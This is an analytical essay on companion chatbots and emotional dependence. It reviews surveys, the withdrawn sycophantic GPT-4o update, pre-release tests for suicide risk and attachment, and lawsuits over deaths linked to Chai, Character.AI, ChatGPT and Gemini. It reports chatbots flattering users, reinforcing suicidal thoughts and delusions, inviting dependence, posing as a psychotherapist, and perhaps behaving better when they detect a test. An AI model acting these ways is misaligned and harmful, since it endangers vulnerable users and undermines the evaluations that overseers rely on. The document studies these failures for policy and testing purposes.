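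In *Living with AI Companions*, some of the same researchers (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to use them more for companionship a year later and to confide in them more. Those who kept up heavy use reported slightly lower wellbeing, which the researchers linked mainly to spending less time with other people in person.

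The links are very weak. By this estimate, someone whose use was one standard deviation more intense at the start would have wellbeing about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later because of continued use. Only 37% of the original group answered the second survey, and people in a crisis may have been among those who didn't. Zhang and colleagues measured current chatbot use, time with other people and wellbeing in the same follow-up survey, so the numbers would look much the same if unhappy people had withdrawn from their friends first and then turned to the chatbot.

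Conversations can reveal behaviour that a questionnaire misses. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, examined chats that adult users of Replika and Character.AI had donated to an earlier study. They removed transcripts that consisted only of role-played stories, which left 114 conversations from 110 people. They drew on earlier research to compile one list of 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance and another of 35 kinds of relational harm. Three to five people labelled each transcript message by message, and a label counted only if a majority agreed. A user's distress counted as harm only if the conversation linked it to the AI.

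At least one overreliance behaviour appeared in 72 conversations (63.2%), and at least one harm in 10.5%. The first figure is less alarming than it seems, because the most common behaviour, treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, included a user asking it about its life as a spy. Users sought comfort from the chatbot in 16 conversations, expressed no need to talk to other people in five, and kept returning compulsively in one. The harms were mostly negative emotions such as anger and distress, with six cases of dependency and one each of displaced human contact and divorce.

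Five transcripts contained 61% of the messages with a sign of overreliance. An average would largely hide the fact that a few people accounted for most of the behaviour.

Nguyen and colleagues found that overreliance often occurred together with harm but didn't necessarily lead to it. Their sample can't show how common overreliance or harm is among users in general, because it included only people who agreed to share private conversations. Many of the transcripts were also short. Where the researchers had usable dates, the median chat history covered only about two and a half hours, which is too short to show dependence developing.

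### Does loneliness or the chatbot come first?

Suppose a man's marriage ends in January. He is miserable, downloads a companion app in February and answers a researcher's survey in March. The survey records a heavy user who is very lonely, although the app played no part in his divorce and may have cheered him up a little.

Many such cases can make a helpful product look harmful. Imagine 1,000 people, 100 of whom have recently separated. Without a companion app, the separated people would score 70 on a loneliness scale and everyone else 40. Half of the separated people and 5% of the others start using one, and it lowers each user's score by 5 points.

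| | Companion users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Recently separated | 50 people, score 65 | 50 people, score 70 |
| Everyone else | 45 people, score 35 | 855 people, score 40 |
| Average score | 51 | 42 |

A survey would find users 9 points lonelier than non-users, even though the app has made every user less lonely. Researchers can adjust for divorce if they ask about it, but they can't ask about everything that makes a person lonely.

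Lonely people seem drawn to companion chatbots. De Freitas and colleagues found that 19.5% of Replika reviews mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of ChatGPT reviews. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) tested both directions over 12 months with more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. On a broad measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, while chatbot use did not significantly predict how connected they later felt. But on a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots felt lonelier afterward.

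It is hard to say which measure deserves more trust. The broad one is more stable, which makes chance results less likely, but it may also be slower to reflect a real change. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes the study as exploratory, and all the answers were self-reported. Folk and Dunn's results provide some evidence of reverse causation, but they don't rule out a loop in which loneliness leads people to a chatbot that then makes them a little lonelier.

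Ibrahim and colleagues mention recent surveys that link frequent personal conversations with AI to anxiety and depression, but they note that the direction of the link is unclear. People who are already depressed may turn to a chatbot because it is available at any hour.

### Who is most at risk

These studies provide more data on isolated adults than on any other vulnerable group, and the results are mixed. The Stanford survey found the lowest wellbeing among companion users with few social ties, but those are also the people most likely to have been unhappy already. Reverse causation isn't a problem in Ibrahim's experiments, and there the effects of flattery were not concentrated among people with weaker social ties. Perhaps flattery sways everyone about equally, and isolation matters because nobody else is around to disagree with the chatbot. None of these studies tests that idea directly.

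Fang and colleagues found more emotional dependence and problematic use among people who trusted the chatbot more and felt more socially attracted to it. These attitudes may contribute to both problems, but the findings are correlations, and people may come to trust a chatbot because they depend on it.

Concern about people with psychosis or suicidal thoughts rests mainly on case reports, press accounts and lawsuits. A well-documented case can show that a chatbot encouraged a delusion, but not how often this happens or whether the person would have become ill anyway. The main outcomes of the companion and sycophancy trials didn't include delusions or suicide. Transluce's tests of crisis conversations used simulated users, so they measured the quality of the replies rather than the effects on real people. Nguyen and colleagues also cite anecdotal evidence of benefit, from research in which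 some users credit companions with easing their suicidal thoughts.

Trials of the usual size are unlikely to settle the matter because the worst outcomes are rare. If none of 981 participants came to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 330. (This upper limit is approximately three divided by the number of participants.) If 1 in 1,000 vulnerable users would have a crisis in a given year without a chatbot, and a chatbot doubled that risk, a trial would need roughly 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also be unethical to give thousands of suicidal people a chatbot that researchers suspected of making them worse.

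Companies can run experiments closer to that scale, as Chai did to find out what kept its users coming back. A company that already tests two versions of a chatbot could also compare how often users of each version mention suicide or stay up all night talking. Because users would be assigned to a version at random, the tendency of lonely people to seek out chatbots could not explain a difference between the versions.

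Evidence about minors is even thinner. Surveys show that many teenagers use chatbots for emotional or social reasons, although the figures depend heavily on the definition. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which about three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion, while Ibrahim and colleagues put the share who turn to chatbots for personal support at 12%. But participants in the trials above were adults or university students. Nguyen's youngest participant was 18, the average age in Cheng's experiments was 38, and the adolescents in JCOTS's figures were simulated.

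Teenagers could be more susceptible than adults because they are still learning how friendships work and have less experience of recovering from a bad one. This is a reasonable ground for caution, but it is inferred from what is known about adolescents in general. The case for protecting minors first is stronger when based on what is at stake than on trial evidence that companions harm minors more than they harm adults.

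The new laws could help fill this gap. New York's restrictions on relationship-like features for minors begin in January 2027, while some other states will still allow those features. Researchers could survey teenagers in New York and in a similar state before and after that date. If loneliness or distress changed only in New York, the law would be a more likely explanation than the teenagers' own choices, since few of them would have moved to another state to keep using these features.

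## Whether emotional dependence can be tested for before release

A comparison between New York and another state would produce results only after teenagers had used these chatbots for months. Capability tiers and licences require an answer before a product's release, which can be hard to get. OpenAI, for example, tested an update to GPT-4o, liked the results and released it in April 2025, then withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic.

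### How the GPT-4o update passed its checks

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update included fresher data, changes to memory and an additional reward signal in training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they produced a chatbot that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. User ratings can favour agreeable replies, and OpenAI believes the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published days earlier, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

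Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual tests of maths, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of that process.

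The only warning came from expert testers who talk to each new model, a step OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers instead of these impressions.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

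OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, even when users like the new version. That is the right lesson, but the promise includes no threshold for how bad a problem has to be to block a launch.

### When an update should trigger a new review

A rule that requires a new review when a model becomes more capable would probably not have stopped this update. Google, which has such a rule, compares new versions with the last one it fully assessed. It does this after later rounds of training, which is when GPT-4o's problem arose. But the comparison draws on the model's origin, size, the types of data it handles and scores on general benchmarks. Google repeats the full assessment only if there is a material gain in capability or performance and that gain could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. An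 update that mainly changed GPT-4o's personality would probably have met neither condition. Even a full assessment would have tested for help with weapons, cyberattacks or deliberate manipulation rather than for flattery.

A trigger based on propensities, which the EU code allows, fits this case better. But a developer can't know that a model has become more sycophantic without measuring its sycophancy, so it has to run the test to find out whether the test is needed. Reviewing each training change separately wouldn't work either, since the changes to GPT-4o looked harmless individually.

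Running a behavioural test on every finished update is simpler and need not be expensive. In *VERA-MH*, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) put the cost of their automated test of how a chatbot responds to suicidal users at around $220.

### A suicide-risk test, step by step

VERA-MH uses one language model to play the user and another to grade the chatbot's replies. Clinicians helped design the 100 user personas, 30 each at high, medium and low risk of suicide and 10 at no risk. Belli and colleagues, most of whom work for the mental health company Spring Health, recommend two conversations per persona, each up to 30 turns long.

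The grading model then answers up to 35 questions, mostly yes or no, about five aspects of the conversation. It starts with the most serious failings under each aspect, and the first one it finds determines the rating.

Suppose a simulated user says she no longer sees the point of getting up. The chatbot replies kindly that it is worried about her safety. It gives her the number of a crisis line and urges her to see a doctor and call her sister, but it never asks whether she is thinking of suicide. The rubric would produce roughly these ratings:

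| Aspect | What the chatbot did | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Detects potential risk | Responded to the warning sign | Best practice |
| Confirms risk | Never asked about suicidal thoughts | High potential for harm |
| Guides to human care | Suggested help but didn't ask what might stop her from seeking it | Suboptimal, low potential for harm |
| Supportive conversation | Was warm without endorsing her hopelessness | Best practice |
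| Follows AI boundaries | Didn't remind her that it was an AI | Suboptimal, low potential for harm |

In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians used an earlier version of the rubric to rate 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the clinicians agreed with each other at 0.77, and the main grading model agreed with their consensus at 0.81. The failure in the example was common. The grading model rated the chatbot as not having checked for suicidal thoughts or immediate danger in half of the conversations. But the four grading models the researchers tried missed 15% to 23% of the cases the clinicians considered most harmful.

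The test has little to do with emotional dependence. A chatbot can fail the last aspect by encouraging someone to rely on AI instead of human help, but none of the main grading model's harmful ratings listed that reason. Perhaps chatbots rarely do this, or do it mainly after more than 20 turns with someone, which was the study's limit.

Spring Health reports that its AI scored 82 out of 100 on VERA-MH, better than general-purpose chatbots, after the company improved its guidance for users waiting for human help. Tests should lead to improvements like this, but Spring Health helped write VERA-MH, so its score isn't independent evidence. Belli and colleagues themselves warn that developers could train a model to do well with the published personas, or report only their best results.

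### Tests for attachment

*Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) comes closer to testing for dependence. A parasocial relationship is a one-sided attachment, such as a viewer's to a television character. The researchers had Claude write 30 conversations between a user and a chatbot. After every message, they asked Claude five times whether the conversation so far showed a parasocial relationship. The table shows how many conversations in each group of ten were flagged, depending on how many of the five answers had to be yes.

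| Yes answers needed | Parasocial | Sycophantic only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| At least three | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| At least one | 10 | 9 | 3 |

The perfect score in the top row deserves less weight because Claude both wrote and judged the conversations. Claude also detected every parasocial conversation within three exchanges, so the attachment must have been obvious almost from the start. In one, the user opened by telling the chatbot that it was the only source they still trusted. Real dependence usually develops more slowly. The confusion with sycophancy matters less in a test before release than it would in a system that interrupts live conversations, because a developer should want to know about both problems.

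*Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes SIM-VAIL, the most relevant of the newer tests. The test gives each simulated user one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or a fear of abandonment, and one of six aims. Users with one of these aims try to become emotionally close to the chatbot and rely on it, sending messages such as "You're all I need". A grading model scores each of the chatbot's replies for 13 kinds of risk, including inviting dependence.

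In 810 conversations with nine models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved best overall and Grok 4 worst. Newer models were generally safer than older ones, except for Grok. Some of the most concerning behaviour occurred with users who sought emotional reliance, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did especially badly with them. Risk tended to rise as a conversation went on, although no conversation lasted more than ten turns. Reducing one kind of risk could increase another, so a single score might not show that a model had become less flattering but worse in some other way.

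The simulated users are designed to probe for weaknesses, so these results show what can go wrong rather than how often it does. A psychiatrist on the research team checked the grading in the preprint. The version in *Nature Medicine*, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), adds a validation study with clinicians.

### Tests with real conversations

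*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tests models on transcripts from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Each model is given up to 20 messages of a real conversation and writes the next reply, and the next test then returns to the original transcript. This avoids using a simulated user, but nobody responds to the model's reply, so the test can't show how the conversation would have continued.

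Every model tested showed less delusional, sycophantic and relationship-related behaviour than the chatbots in the original transcripts, but none was free of problems. Models that were newer, larger or reasoned for longer weren't consistently better. Including more of the earlier conversation made GPT-5.4 more likely to give delusional replies and less likely to discourage violence. A test with short conversations could therefore make the model look safer than it is.

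Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes another 2026 test, in which six major models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than less obvious danger across 300 role plays designed by 50 clinicians. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that Transluce found single replies increasingly contain both help and harm. For example, a model might urge a user to seek support and then write the farewell note they asked for, and a test that only checked for a crisis number would pass that reply.

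These results are already dated, since OpenAI had moved on from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6.2 by November 2026.

### What simulated conversations miss

A heavy user can complete 30 turns in an evening, and VERA-MH treats every conversation as the user's first. In Kirk's trial, the gap in attachment between warm and cold versions of a model grew over a month, while the gap in enjoyment shrank. A test lasting a few minutes would have missed both changes. Memory could make the difference larger. OpenAI found that memory worsened the effects of sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory increased them broadly.

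Simulated users can write that they feel attached, but they have no friends, so testing with them can't show whether a chatbot leads people to neglect theirs. VERA-MH instructs its simulated users to leave once they think they will learn nothing more, and many left in apparent frustration, whereas someone who depends on a chatbot keeps using it. DeepMind's manipulation studies used real people, but only for single sessions.

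Simulated people are also too alike. *The Average Patient* (2026) had 17 models fill in symptom questionnaires as psychiatric patients and compared their answers with those of real people who had the same total scores. The simulated patients' answers varied 1.5 to 11 times less. On a standard depression questionnaire, they gave nearly every symptom a middling score, while real people were more likely to have some symptoms and not others. Larger models and better prompts reduced the problem but did not solve it. A few users seem to account for most emotional dependence, and a hundred similar personas may include nobody like them. A partial remedy is to base each simulated patient on a real person's symptoms, which restored half to two thirds of the missing variation in simulated interviews.

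A model may also behave better if it recognises a test. The clinicians in Bentley's study found the simulated users' communication style only somewhat realistic, and some noted that these users repeated themselves. A capable model could probably notice this too. Real transcripts are harder to recognise as a test, although a model might still find clues in how researchers present them.

A developer usually tests its model before an app provider adds a persona and memory, which may change how the model behaves. When Moore and colleagues retested GPT-4o, which had produced most of the original transcripts, it behaved much better. They expected some improvement because they had deliberately selected harmful conversations, but they suspect that the original product's instructions and memory may also have played a part. App providers could address this by testing the finished product. VERA-MH needs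 only text input and output, and even a small company could afford it. But it would still miss features outside the text, such as break reminders or a handover to a human.

A failed test is therefore more informative than a passed one. If a chatbot tells a simulated user that she needs nobody else, the developer has a good reason to delay the release, even if the simulation is crude. A pass shows only that the chatbot avoided the most obvious mistakes. A regulator could reasonably require such a test as part of the risk assessments in the proposed EU KIDS Act, but shouldn't accept a pass as proof that a product won't make children dependent.

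### Releasing an update to a few users first

A staged release can measure what happens to real people. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o on a small scale, but it looked at ratings, preferences and usage, which can all improve when a chatbot becomes more flattering. A better trial would last longer and ask users about their sleep, their friendships and whether they had tried to cut down on using the chatbot. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, so a month-long trial of each would have been inconvenient but possible.

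OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened attachment. The trial would need about 16,000 people on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting an update that doubled this share, assuming it could identify every case correctly. That is a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users but more than many companion apps have.

Consent is a harder problem. OpenAI has also planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try some updates before launch. They would know they were in a test, but people who enjoy trying new software may differ from those most at risk. Randomly assigning ordinary users gives a fairer comparison, but some would unknowingly receive a version that might make them more dependent, and the company would have to examine their private conversations to find out.

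### Monitoring after release

Monitoring caught the GPT-4o problem in about three days, after every pre-release test missed it. But that problem was unusually easy to notice. If an update gradually led people to see less of their friends, two days of feedback wouldn't reveal it. A company would have to track the same users for months.

A company could start by tracking hours of use and time of day, which reveals relatively little about a person but can't distinguish dependence from enjoyment. Having another model read the conversations would reveal more but intrude much further on privacy. The parasocial detector is meant for live use, but it requires about ten times as many tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) as an ordinary chatbot. A company could avoid most of that processing, and protect some privacy, by checking only a random sample of conversations.

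False alarms are another problem. Suppose a detector finds every user with heightened attachment and wrongly flags just 1% of the others. Among 100,000 users, it would flag 150 correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. Warning all of them about dependence would annoy or upset many people who were fine. The totals for two versions of a chatbot could still be compared, because false alarms should affect both about equally, but detecting the same doubling would take about 86,000 people per version instead of 16,000. The parasocial detector's best setting raised no false alarms in 20 conversations, but with so few conversations the true rate could be as high as 14%.

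### Access for outside researchers

Outside researchers could check whether a company's monitoring is accurate, but they would need some access to what users write. For Transluce's evaluation, OpenAI and Anthropic scanned users' chats and sent the researchers anonymised patterns, which made the simulated users more realistic. Axios reports that the companies didn't share the conversations themselves. Withholding them protects users fairly well, though the companies still scanned the chats. It also means Transluce had to trust the companies' summaries.

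Moore and colleagues instead asked people to donate their transcripts. Researchers can read donated conversations in full and don't have to rely on a company's account of them. But *DelusionEval* drew on only 18 people, some of them found through a project that connects researchers with those affected. Such a sample can show how conversations go wrong but not how often. Donors can consent only for themselves, but people who confide in a chatbot often write about their partners, parents and friends.

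As a compromise, researchers could write the detector, and the company could run it on its own servers and return only the totals. No transcript would leave the company, and the researchers could decide what counts as a sign of dependence. They would still need a way to verify that the company had run the detector on a fair sample, perhaps through an auditor allowed to inspect a few conversations whose users had consented.

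## Which schemes would have covered the known cases

Lawsuits have made public some conversations that companies would probably never have shared with outside researchers. Families found them on the devices of people who had died, and their lawyers quoted them in complaints. The known cases, four deaths and one regulator's fine, let us test capability tiers and the alternatives on real products.

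The cases are not a representative sample. Fraser and colleagues call such incidents "sentinel events", which show plausible routes to serious harm but don't establish that chatbots generally cause it. They also suspect that many cases go unrecorded, because coroners and doctors rarely ask whether someone had been using a chatbot.

### The Belgian man and Chai

A Belgian father died by suicide in early 2023 after talking for about six weeks with a character on Chai, an app whose later engagement experiments used small models. He was already extremely anxious about climate change before the conversations. Fraser and colleagues say the exchanges reinforced his suicidal thoughts. His widow, who gave the conversations to the newspaper *La Libre*, believed he would still be alive without them. No court is known to have ruled on the chatbot's role.

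The chatbot ran on a version of GPT-J. EleutherAI, a largely volunteer research group, had trained GPT-J and published its weights in 2021 for anyone to use. Chai fine-tuned the model and ran the app. One of Chai's founders told the news site Vice that it would be wrong to blame EleutherAI, since Chai had made the chatbot more emotional and engaging. After the death, Chai added a feature that pointed users to help when they wrote about suicide.

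### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google that October. According to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide of Son* (2025), she alleged that Character.AI had programmed its chatbots to pose as "a real person, a licensed psychotherapist, and an adult lover", and that her son died moments after his last exchange with one of them.

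Character.AI trained its own model and ran the app. Google's role was disputed. Character.AI's founders had worked at Google before starting the company, and Garcia argued that Google had contributed to the technology.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case. The companies had argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech, but she found that they had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" are speech. Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*, a statement from Garcia's side, reports that claims against Character.AI, its founders and Google went ahead. Conway treated the app as a product for alleged defects in its design, but not for those in the ideas its characters expressed, a distinction close to the one between relational and content-based measures.

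A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the decision did not establish what caused the death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and a jury will probably never decide the question.

### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o. OpenAI had trained the model and offered the chatbot. His parents sued in San Francisco that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). They allege that ChatGPT drew him away from his family and helped him plan his death. They also allege that OpenAI blocked conversations when people asked for copyrighted material, but not when they talked about self-harm.

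OpenAI denies responsibility. It says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he broke the terms of use by getting around its safeguards.

The case is now one of 33 that Judge Ethan Schulman is handling together in San Francisco, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The cases are at an early stage, and Schulman approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers only in August 2026 (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)).

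What the families must prove depends on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product is liable even if it took reasonable care. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains the Raines' argument that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. If the court agrees, the families will have to prove carelessness, which is harder. Conway's ruling, from a federal court in Florida, doesn't bind Schulman.

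### Jonathan Gavalas and Gemini

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, began using Google's Gemini for ordinary purposes such as help with his writing. His father alleges that within two months the chatbot had drawn him into a delusion in which he scouted a violent "mission" before taking his own life. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026) reports that the father sued Google in federal court in San Jose on 4 March 2026. According to press accounts, the chatbot ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google trained the model and ran the app.

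Google replied that Gemini had made clear it was an AI and had referred Gavalas to crisis hotlines several times, according to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* (2026). No court has tested the father's allegations. As of April 2026, Google had not filed a formal answer, and the court had set the first case conference for June.

### Replika and the Italian data regulator

Replika's case involves no death. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka, the American company behind the app, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million because the company had lacked a valid legal basis for using people's data, given them an inadequate privacy notice, and not checked ages despite claiming to exclude minors.

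These findings come from a regulator's investigation, so they are better established than the lawsuits' allegations. But the Garante didn't need to decide whether Replika had made anyone dependent. Luka has used its own models and, at one time, OpenAI's GPT-3. The Garante has opened a second investigation into how Luka trained its system.

### Which schemes reach which products

The table treats each scheme as if it had been in force where the user lived. The compute threshold is the EU's, the design law is California's 2025 law, and the tier based on use and number of users follows China's rules. The last column covers both a licence for the most capable models and North Carolina's proposed licence for chatbots that deal substantially with health information.

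| Product | Compute threshold | Company capability tier | Design law | Use and number of users | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chai | No | No framework | Yes | Yes | Frontier: no. Health: probably |
| Character.AI | Probably not | No framework | Yes | Yes | Frontier: probably not. Health: probably |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | Very probably | Yes, but cleared for release | Probably | Unclear | Frontier: probably. Health: arguably |
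| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Very probably | Yes, but cleared for release | Probably | Unclear | Frontier: probably. Health: arguably |
| Replika | Almost certainly not | No framework | Yes | Yes | Frontier: no. Health: probably |

Chai's first cell is based on an estimate of training compute. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text. GPT-J has 6 billion parameters and was trained on about 400 billion tokens, so its training took about 1.4 × 10^22 operations, around one seven-hundredth of the EU threshold. Chai's fine-tuning of GPT-J would have added very little.

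Character.AI never published its training compute. If its model was below the threshold, the European Commission could still have designated it, and may consider the number of users among other factors when making that decision. But the decision would have applied only to Character.AI, so it would not have covered Chai.

The entries for company tiers are the easiest to misread, because a "yes" there didn't lead to any restriction. OpenAI still had its persuasion tier when it released GPT-4o in 2024, and it graded the model "medium", the highest grade that allowed release. Adam Raine used that model, which complicates the argument that OpenAI should have kept the tier. Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of its thresholds, although the model set off an alert for cyberattacks. Google announced its manipulation threshold in September 2025, months after releasing the model and weeks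 before Gavalas died.

California's law probably covers ChatGPT and Gemini, since neither seems to fit its exemptions, which include video games, smart speakers and bots used only for purposes such as customer service. A case now in federal court may soon require a ruling on whether the law covers Gemini. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) describes the suit, which concerns a 13-year-old girl. Her lawyers allege that she came across Gemini in Google's search engine on a school computer, that she was soon exchanging thousands of messages a month with it, and that it helped her plan her suicide. One of their claims is under California's companion chatbot law, and if it succeeds, a company could have the duties of a companion chatbot provider because of a feature on its search page. But her parents live in North Carolina, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI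 Fueled Suicide Plot*, so Google may dispute whether California's law protects her.

China's rules are harder to apply to general-purpose chatbots because they depend on whether a service provides continuing emotional interaction. Gavalas's father says Gemini provided this to his son, but most people use it for other things. The user threshold is easier to apply. China requires a second assessment at one million registered users, and the title of a 2023 paper by Chai's researchers includes the phrase "Millions of Users".

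Virginia's legislature considered two chatbot bills, neither of which passed. The Senate bill would have applied regardless of a chatbot's purpose. JCOTS reports that it defined chatbots broadly and applied to operators with at least 500,000 monthly users worldwide. It would very probably have covered ChatGPT and Gemini, and probably the three companion apps. The House bill had no minimum size but covered only chatbots that simulate a lasting relationship, so it would have applied to even a tiny companion app but perhaps not to ChatGPT.

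In the licence column, all five products fall outside the FDA's rules for medical devices if their makers don't claim to treat an illness. Laws on professional titles cover only characters that pose as professionals. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026 over a character called "Emilie" that presented itself as a doctor of psychiatry, and Garcia's complaint contains a similar allegation about a psychotherapist. A state could win such a case without changing the romantic personas.

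### Laws that came later

None of the chatbot laws was in force when these four people died. The Belgian man died before any AI company had published a capability framework and before the EU had passed the AI Act. When Sewell Setzer died, the frameworks were voluntary and Character.AI had none. Adam Raine died about seven months before New York's first chatbot law took effect and almost nine months before California's. Gavalas died in October 2025. The EU's duties for general-purpose models had begun that August, but they don't protect people in Florida.

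Italy's Garante acted under the EU's existing general data protection rules, which had applied since 2018. It could act quickly because it didn't have to prove that the app had harmed anyone. The same rules applied to Chai in Belgium, where a regulator could in principle have asked the same questions about legal basis and age checks, although this might not have helped a grown man who had chosen to use it.

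The American lawsuits also rest mainly on older law. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mostly for claiming that its products were safe when they were not (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to build dependency. Florida had filed a similar suit in June, so courts in nine states will consider much the same claims. The courts can rule without classifying ChatGPT as a companion or measuring its capabilities, but they can act only after the harm has happened, and the judgments may take years.

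### Whether the duties would have changed the outcome

A law can cover a product without requiring anything that would have saved the user. Nearly all American chatbot laws require chatbots to disclose that they are AI and refer users in crisis to help. OpenAI says in its defence that ChatGPT told Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times. Google likewise says that Gemini told Gavalas it was an AI and referred him to hotlines. If the companies are right, their chatbots were already doing most of what those laws would have required before the two users died.

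A stronger duty would involve someone outside the conversation. China's rules require providers to contact a user's emergency contact when the user's life appears to be in danger. That could have helped in both cases, provided the company recognised the danger. The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of their son's messages for self-harm, which, if true, means the systems had detected the danger. After his death, OpenAI introduced alerts to parents.

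OpenAI began releasing the sycophantic update to GPT-4o about two weeks after Raine died, so a test that caught it would not have helped him. A test of emotional reliance on the earlier version he used might have helped, since OpenAI's later scores suggest that there was a lot to improve, but OpenAI's release process did not include one at the time.

Gemini 2.5 Pro is a better candidate for a behavioural test. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that it did especially badly with simulated users who wanted to rely on it emotionally. Their test didn't exist before the model's release, but Google could have run a similar one, and a required minimum score might have led it to retrain the model. Nobody knows whether a better score would have changed the model's conversation with Gavalas, whose alleged delusions went far beyond reliance.

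In Sewell Setzer's case, a design or age rule would most directly address what his mother alleges. New York will forbid operators to offer minors a chatbot that implies a personal relationship, and China forbids virtual partners for anyone under 18. Either rule would have prohibited a romantic character for a 14-year-old. Character.AI accepted American users from the age of 13, so he didn't have to lie about his age to join. Under a ban he might have lied or gone to another app. Still, I think a rule is more likely to have changed events in this case than in the others, because it would have removed the character that allegedly harmed him. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for minors in 2025.

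The simplest duty, to provide a crisis feature, might have mattered only for the Belgian man, since Chai seems not to have had one until after he died. A short test at launch with a simulated suicidal user would probably have shown that it was missing. Bans on romantic or flattering features for minors would not have covered him or Gavalas, because both were adults.

A more recent death offers some evidence of how well the newer measures work. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, when California's law was in force and OpenAI had been testing for emotional reliance for half a year. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*) that conversations with ChatGPT about ancient philosophy had convinced the boy that a character like his was bound to suffer. The family alleges that when he wrote about suicide,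 ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone. If the allegations are true, OpenAI's tests didn't prevent a very bad series of replies. The case is weaker evidence about California's law, which may not have applied to a user in Lebanon.

The compute threshold would probably have made the least difference. Its duties would have applied to OpenAI and Google, but on the stricter reading of the EU code, neither company had to treat emotional dependence as a systemic risk. The duty to report deaths might have protected later users, because an official who received several similar reports about GPT-4o in 2025 could have asked OpenAI how it was responding.

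### Model developers and app providers

For ChatGPT and Gemini, it makes little difference whether a law names the developer or the provider, because one company is both. It matters for Chai, which used a model built on EleutherAI's GPT-J. EleutherAI published GPT-J about two years before the Belgian man died, and afterwards it couldn't see what Chai's users wrote, correct the model on Chai's servers or take it back. Most of the safeguards in company frameworks, such as monitoring, account bans and staged release, depend on the developer still running the model.

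EleutherAI could have trained GPT-J to respond carefully to people in distress before publishing it, but Chai could then have trained that behaviour away, deliberately or by accident, while making the model more engaging. A duty on EleutherAI would therefore have been weak protection. A duty on Chai would have covered its choice of training data, the characters it wrote or hosted, and its decisions about what happened when a user mentioned suicide.

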